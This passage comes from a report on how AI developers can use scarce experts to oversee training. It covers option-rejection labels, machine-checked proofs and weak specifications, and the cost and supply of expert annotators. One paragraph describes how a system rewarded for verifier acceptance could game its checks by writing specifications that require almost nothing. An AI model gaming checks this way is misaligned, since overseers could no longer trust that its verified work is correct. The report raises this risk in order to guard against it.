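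The random choice matters because it makes every wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out. A developer can then work out the system's accuracy from how often it avoids the rejected option. With K options,

accuracy = (K − 1) × share of rejected options avoided − (K − 2)

If there are four options and the system avoids the rejected one 90 percent of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent. It is therefore wrong on 30 percent of questions. Each wrong answer has a one in three chance of being the option the specialist rejected, so the system picks the rejected option on 10 percent of questions.

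A "not this option" label contains less information than a full answer. To estimate accuracy equally precisely, the developer needs more labels by a factor of

1 + (K − 2) / accuracy

With four options and a system that is right 70 percent of the time, it takes about 3.9 rejections to match one full answer. If specialists answer 100 questions, they will say yes to about 25 and no to about 75. The 75 rejections are worth about 19 full answers, so all 100 labels are worth about 44 full answers. With 16 options and a system that is right 20 percent of the time, it takes 71 rejections to match one full answer, so rejections are almost useless.

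Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. On a set of US medical exam questions, a small version of GPT-5 was 92.7 percent accurate by the full answer key. Estimates from 300 "not this option" labels also averaged 92.7 percent but were nearly twice as uncertain as estimates from 300 ordinary labels. On Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, "not this option" labels gave an estimate of 11 percent, with a standard deviation of 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19 percent.

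They also used the labels to guide a program that searched for better ways of prompting an AI model and combining its answers. The resulting systems did better than ones people had designed by hand. This is evidence that weak labels can help improve a system, although the search didn't train the model itself.

None of these experiments involved specialists. The researchers generated the labels from the answer keys, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, are sometimes unsure, and have overlapping fields. Yin and colleagues mention these problems and point to existing methods for handling them. Specialists also have to know where their field ends, which people often misjudge. A cardiologist who wrongly rules out the heart gives the developer a false label that no other specialist will correct, because each question goes to only one.

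The method also works better for measuring average accuracy than for settling a particular case. When one specialist rejects a cause of the chest pain, three possible causes remain. The developer can find the answer by asking the other specialists, but then has to pay for up to four judgments per question.

Many questions don't divide into options that belong to different fields. The right dose of gabapentin depends on the patient's kidneys, her other drugs and her pain, so an answer such as "400 mg" doesn't fall within any one specialist's field. Yin and colleagues suggest rephrasing some open questions. When software fails, for example, each engineer can say whether the fault lies in their own component. A developer could likewise ask a kidney specialist whether a recommended dose is wrong because of the estimate of kidney function, and a pharmacist whether it is wrong because of the drug's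 interactions. But if the error lies in how the parts fit together, both could correctly say that their part is fine.

### Letting a computer check the result

In mathematics and programming, a computer can sometimes replace the overseer's judgment entirely. Someone first writes a claim in a formal language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning. An AI system writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker tests each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again.

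Checking a proof by computer can save experts a lot of reading, as Fermat's Last Theorem shows. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took experts months to check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody needs to read those lines to trust the result. Lean, the software that checked the proof, found that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that Claude's theorem matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. For a new theorem, the library may have no statement to compare with, so a mathematician has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it.

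Claude has also proved properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes. Programmers often test software by feeding it large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned 239 such tests into formal claims that the program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq accepted them. The work took a few weeks.

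Writing these claims took little new expertise, because programmers had already written the tests, and almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash. The guarantee is correspondingly narrow. It applies to programs that do one thing at a time on a simplified model of a computer, and the libraries may have other bugs. A dose calculator proven never to crash could still recommend 800 mg of gabapentin to the woman who should get less.

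### Whether the formal statement means what people wanted

To prove that the calculator gives correct doses, someone has to write a specification, a formal statement of what "correct" means. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a specification that is too weak. A program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be zero or more. For the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0 instead of 7, and the verifier accepts the program because 0 meets the specification.

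They also repeated an existing method in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On a set of simple programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But nearly 95 percent of these made no formal claim about what their result should be, so the verifier had checked only basic properties, such as whether the program would finish. Only 1.9 percent had a proof tied to a separate specification. The programs weren't necessarily wrong, because the method used examples with expected results instead of formal claims. But someone who saw only the 99.1 percent figure would have learned very little about whether the programs were correct.

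Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a specification. Among programs in which every part had passed this check, 11 percent on one set of tasks and 15 percent on another still failed hidden tests, though some of these failures may have come from errors in translating the programs or in the tests. For one set, the researchers also checked whether the specifications accepted right results and rejected wrong ones. Of 1,316 programs that had both a proof and a clean test result, only 535 had specifications that passed this further check.

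A specification can also be too strict. *VERINA* (2025), a test of how well AI models write verified programs, shows one that excluded valid inputs because a model wrote "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". A single symbol could matter as much for gabapentin, whose label starts the range for moderate kidney disease at a clearance of 30. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether 29.6 counts as 30, which is a medical decision as well as a logical one.

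The reader of a specification therefore needs two kinds of knowledge. Dafny (2025), in a post on the language's website, says that most software developers have never learned the logic that verification requires. A kidney specialist is even less likely to know it, and a logician may not know that the formula fails when kidney function is changing. If the specification repeats the label's formula, the computer will prove that the calculator follows it, even for the 25-year-old. One remedy is for the two experts to work through test cases together. The specialist lists patients and the doses they should and shouldn't get, and the logician confirms that the specification accepts the right doses and rejects the wrong ones.

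People also have to judge the assumptions behind a proof. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a claim that developers had formally verified a system called SP1, and listed assumptions that the proofs didn't cover, for example that certain lookup tables were correct and that separately proved parts fitted together. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the results from Vempaty and colleagues support their conclusion.

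A weak specification would do more harm in training than in a single project. If a developer lets a system write its own specifications and rewards it whenever the verifier accepts its work, the easiest way for the system to earn the reward is to write specifications that require almost nothing. People, or a process the system can't influence, should therefore write the specifications.

### Comparing the four approaches

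| Approach | What experts still have to do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics and written principles | Write criteria that wrong answers can't easily meet, and check the grading model on a sample | Cases in which nobody can say beforehand what a good answer must contain |
| Training on easier problems | Provide correct answers to a test set of hard problems | Problems too hard for anyone to test, and rules that make no difference in easy cases |
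| Specialists who rule out options | Recognize whether one option in their own field is correct | Questions without fixed options, and answers that depend on several fields at once |
| Machine-checked proofs | Write or check the formal statement and its assumptions | Questions that people can't state formally, including most questions in medicine, law and writing |

Proofs give the strongest assurance, but for the smallest range of tasks. Rubrics cover a much wider range and are supported by direct evidence from training. Training on easier problems requires the least expert work during training, but it gives the least assurance about any particular answer. Dividing a question among specialists is the method least tested with people, and for now it is best used to measure a system's accuracy.

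A developer can combine these methods. For example, a computer could verify that a gabapentin dosing calculator follows the drug's label. A rubric could require the AI system to ask whether the patient's kidney function is stable and then use the calculator. A specialist would write that requirement and supply a test set of unusual patients.

If one of these few experts writes a wrong criterion or approves a wrong specification, this creates a systematic error across every answer that the model or the computer checks against it, whereas an annotator who misjudges an answer adds only one wrong label to the training data. The developer should use some of the time it saves to have a second expert try to write a bad answer that passes the check.

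## Estimating how many people qualify and what they cost

Even methods that save experts' time need some experts, so a developer should find out whether there are enough before choosing a protocol. The qualifying pool includes only people who have the required skill and are available to do the work. For everyday medical questions, the pool is, by a rough estimate, a few thousand people in the United States, while for a rare disease it could be three people worldwide.

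### From judgments to working hours

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell could not rule out that training a highly capable AI system would take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions, such as answering a question or judging a debate. They gave no calculation, so both figures are only orders of magnitude. They reasoned that developers who don't know how many judgments they need will want a lot, because more judgments reduce noise.

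Suppose that the training takes ten million judgments. Irving and Askell told the judges of one trial debate to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes on it. At 15 minutes each,

10,000,000 × 15 minutes = 2,500,000 hours

A full-time year is about 2,000 hours, so this is 1,250 years of full-time work. Someone who works ten hours a week for 50 weeks contributes 500 hours, so 5,000 such people could finish in a year.

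Fifteen minutes is a short time for a skilled judgment. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) describes a woman who rated Google's AI answers. Her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. The professionals who compared long documents for GDPval took more than an hour per comparison. Even at one hour each, ten million judgments would take 5,000 full-time years, and having three people judge every item would triple that.

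Testing applicants also takes time. A test of 50 items at 15 minutes each lasts 12.5 hours. If one applicant in three passes, 15,000 people must take it to yield 5,000 overseers. Their time adds 187,500 paid hours, or 7.5 percent. A test of 200 items would add 30 percent.

### The market for expert annotators

Developers hire many of these people through intermediaries. One of the biggest is Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that screens professionals with AI-led video interviews and sells their work to developers. In November 2026, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that investors had put in $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. He also claimed that Mercor's network had more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models".

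*The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, reports that Mercor pays only 30,000 contractors, a total of more than $4 million a day. Nearly all of the five million must be people who have registered, or worked in the past, but have no work from Mercor now. Registration also doesn't show that someone would pass a developer's test or accept the job.

The figure of 30,000 also comes from Mercor, but two articles define it differently. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) reports it as the number of contractors Mercor hired in 2025, 80 percent of them in the United States. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives it as the number who work in a typical week.

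A document on Mercor's finances, obtained by the news site The Information, supports at least the pay figure. 茄子 (2026) summarizes the document in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026, and about two thirds of it goes to contractors. Contractors therefore receive about $3.7 million a day.

We can also use these numbers to estimate roughly how much the contractors work. Four million dollars a day is about $930 a week for each of 30,000 people. Mercor's website listed an average rate of $86 an hour in January, according to Angelo, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reports $110 for October. At those rates, the average contractor would work 8 to 11 hours a week, and all of them together would work 250,000 to 330,000 hours a week. Mercor's workforce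 could therefore supply 2.5 million hours in about two months, so the total number of hours is not the obstacle, but many of those hours come from people who couldn't judge a given question.

A developer can't find out how many experts there are by adding up the networks of Mercor and its competitors, because the same people work for several of these companies. For example, Human Resources Director mentions a biology professor who took jobs through both Mercor and Handshake. Handshake began as a job site for graduates. Its AI training business was bringing in nearly $1 billion a year, up from a rate of $550 million in January, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Another large competitor is Scale AI, in which Meta invested more than $14 billion in 2025. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That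 Last?* (2026), an opinion column, also names Surge AI and Turing.

### What ten million judgments would cost

The highest advertised rates are far above the median. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, experts in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120. The job board AITraining.jobs reports in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) that the median of 3,262 advertised rates was $50 on December 5.

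Rates also vary widely between companies. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, gives a median for medical and nursing work of $180 an hour at Handshake and $37 at Invisible. Some of that gap probably reflects different qualifications and countries. EconoTimes points out that listings don't show how steadily people can get paid hours.

The crowd rate comes from Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, which puts average pay for AI trainers of all kinds at about $31 an hour, with the lowest rates around $12. The table applies four rates to 2.5 million hours. The last column assumes that the developer hires through a company that, like Mercor, pays trainers two thirds of what it receives.

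| Hourly rate | Whose rate it is | Paid to overseers | Developer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31 | AI trainers of all kinds, on average | $78 million | $116 million |
| $110 | Mercor's contractors, on average | $275 million | $413 million |
| $180 | Medical staff at the best-paying company compared | $450 million | $675 million |
| $400 | Civil rights attorneys, at most | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |

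Medical staff would cost a little more than Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 ($614 million). A large developer might be able to pay that once, but probably not for every new model.

At these rates, a specialist costs 5.8 times as much as an average trainer. In the earlier example with random errors, one specialist judgment was worth about five crowd-worker judgments for training. Crowd workers would therefore be slightly better value, provided that both take equally long per judgment and the crowd workers don't share mistakes that specialists avoid.

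### From a count of experts to a qualifying pool

Official statistics are a better starting point for estimating supply than companies' networks. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS) counted 1,020,705 physicians and other medical specialists with an active certificate on June 30, 2026. Another 1,058,950 people with doctorates in science or engineering lived in the United States in 2023, according to NCSES's *U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers, by field of doctorate*. Mercor's network of five million is more than twice the size of these two groups combined, so most of its members can't belong to either group.

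The totals shrink quickly as the subject gets narrower. About 275,000 of the scientists have doctorates in the life sciences, but only 21,150 of those are in agriculture and food. ABMS (2025) lists 2,890 active specialists in medical genetics and 2,839 in colon and rectal surgery. The American board for medical genetics has awarded only 197 certificates in medical biochemical genetics, which deals with inherited disorders of metabolism (ABMGG, 2026). That total includes anyone who has since retired or died, although the board awarded 150 of them in 2015 or later. Developers look for expertise this narrow. Human Resources Director reports that Mercor has advertised for a physicist who specializes in general relativity and a physician who knows Rwanda's primary care system.

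The table applies four filters to two groups. The first group judges answers about ordinary adult medicine, such as a dose of gabapentin. The second judges treatment plans for newborns with a rare metabolic disorder. Other countries train such specialists too, so the example assumes that 500 people worldwide could judge these plans.

| Filter | Share who remain | Ordinary medicine | Rare metabolic disorders |
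|---|---|---|---|
| Starting count | | 1,020,705 | 500 |
| Know the subject well enough | Half; all | 510,000 | 500 |
| Pass the test | One third | 170,000 | 170 |
| Have ten free hours a week | One fifth | 34,000 | 33 |
| Are willing to do the work | One tenth | 3,400 | 3 |
| Judgments they can make in a year | | 6.8 million | 6,000 |

The shares are guesses. The pass rate is higher than in the recruitment projects described earlier because these applicants already have medical training. Ten free hours a week is about what Mercor's contractors seem to work, but some jobs require more. Mercor's *Radiologist* listing, at $125 to $140 an hour, is for 20 hours a week, which would be difficult for a doctor with a full-time job. According to NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*, 908,700 scientists with doctorates, or 86 percent, also had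 jobs in 2023.

Errors in the guesses multiply. Halving all four shares for ordinary medicine would reduce the pool to about 210 people, and doubling them would increase it to about 54,000. The filters also aren't independent. Recent graduates may have more free time than experienced specialists but be less likely to pass the test. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists recent graduates with advanced degrees among the people who do this work, along with laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and employees with a side job.

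A developer can replace most of the guesses by running a pilot. The developer could invite a random sample of certified physicians, tell them the pay rate and hours, and count how many pass the test and start work. The sample has to be large. If 3 of 1,000 invited physicians start, the pool could be from about 600 to 9,000 people. If 30 of 10,000 start, the range narrows to about 2,000 to 4,400.

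### What makes qualified people leave or refuse

Expert annotation is unstable work. 凤凰网's feature follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist and marketing writer who joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She was out of work and had been counting on the money to rent an apartment, so when another offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. A specialist with a busy practice has little reason to accept such terms. Tired people working at night are likely to make more mistakes.

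Conditions can also get worse after people start. The biology professor who worked for Mercor and Handshake told The New York Times that the pay had looked attractive, but that her hours grew, her deadlines tightened and her supervisors' feedback was demoralizing. Mercor also required Katya to install monitoring software. People who handle patients' records may be unable to allow this on a work computer.

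Some experts don't want to train their replacement. Human Resources Director describes a speech and language pathologist who corrected a model's Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor. The model absorbed her corrections within about a week. She came to feel that she was making it "more of a monster", and has since left the industry for a job in sales. The pay persuades others, such as a Mercor contractor who told Advisor Perspectives that they would never again earn as much as they did then. These are individual stories, and no survey shows how many qualified people refuse the work for reasons like the pathologist's.

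AI can also increase the supply of overseers by displacing people from other work. Katya, for example, had lost her previous work to ChatGPT. Such losses make writers easier to recruit, but they don't much help a developer who needs physicians, as long as hospitals still want to employ them.

Contracts may shrink the pool further if they bar experts from training competing models. It is hard to tell how common such terms are, because the contractors work under what Advisor Perspectives calls "hefty non-disclosure agreements". The terms could also be hard to obey, since a contractor may not know whose model she is training. Katya didn't, because her managers referred only to "the client". A developer would lose 9 percent of its pool if a rival had exclusive contracts with 300 of the 3,400 physicians, but it would lose a third of its specialists in rare metabolic disorders if the rival had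 such a contract with just one of them.

Conflicts of interest are also harder to avoid in small fields. A physician who advises a drug company shouldn't judge answers that compare its drug with a competitor's. A developer can easily replace that physician if thousands of others qualify. But among 500 specialists in one group of diseases, many will have written the studies or guidelines that an answer relies on, or worked with someone who did. The developer should ask about such ties before the test, and may have to accept people who disclose them if nobody else is available.

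A developer that relies on one company can also lose its whole supply at once. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子's summary.

Some people would come back if a developer guaranteed a minimum number of paid hours, gave notice before ending a project and let them work when it suited them. This is cheap for small pools. Ten guaranteed hours a week at $180 an hour cost $90,000 a year per person, or $270,000 for three specialists. Doubling the specialists' pay would add another $270,000, whereas doubling pay for all ten million judgments would add $450 million.

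Higher pay can make experts more willing to do the work, and perhaps more available, but it can't quickly produce more people who know the subject. US universities awarded 57,862 research doctorates in 2023, up less than 1 percent from the year before, according to NCSES. In medical biochemical genetics, the American board certified 31 people in 2023 and 30 in 2025.

### Fewer judgments or more people

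The next table shows how the estimate changes under different assumptions. In the first case, the 3,400 physicians make all ten million judgments. In the second, one judgment in a thousand concerns rare metabolic disorders, and the three specialists make those 10,000. Everyone works ten hours a week for $180 an hour, and the costs exclude the hiring company's share.

| Change | Ordinary medicine | Rare metabolic disorders |
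|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months, $450 million | 20 months, $450,000 |
| Twice as many people | 9 months, $450 million | 10 months, $450,000 |
| Three judgments per item | 4.4 years, $1.35 billion | 5 years, $1.35 million |
| An hour per judgment | 6 years, $1.8 billion | 7 years, $1.8 million |
| A hundredth of the judgments | Under a week, $4.5 million | About a week, $4,500 |

Doubling the pool halves the time but saves no money, and it would probably raise the cost, because the developer would have to pay more to attract the additional people. Making a hundredth as many judgments reduces both time and cost a hundredfold. Fifty people working ten hours a week could then make all 100,000 judgments in a year, so the developer could keep only the best 50 of the 3,400 physicians. Or it could have physicians spend several hours on each judgment instead of 15 minutes.

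Debate could bring such a reduction if each dispute ends in one small judgment, and rubrics could if a model applies them to many answers. But the time saved depends on how often the developer reuses the expert's work. Katya's tasks, which included writing a question, an ideal answer and a list of criteria, took several hours each. Suppose a task takes three hours and a model then uses the criteria to grade 16 answers, as in one pass of the medical training experiment described earlier. The expert has replaced four hours of grading with three hours of writing. To save 99 percent of the time, the developer would have to use each list of criteria for 1,200 answers.

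The developer also needs enough judgments to test the system. A hundredth of 10,000 is 100, but showing that the system's error rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 treatment plans without a mistake, which the specialists would need 75 hours to judge.
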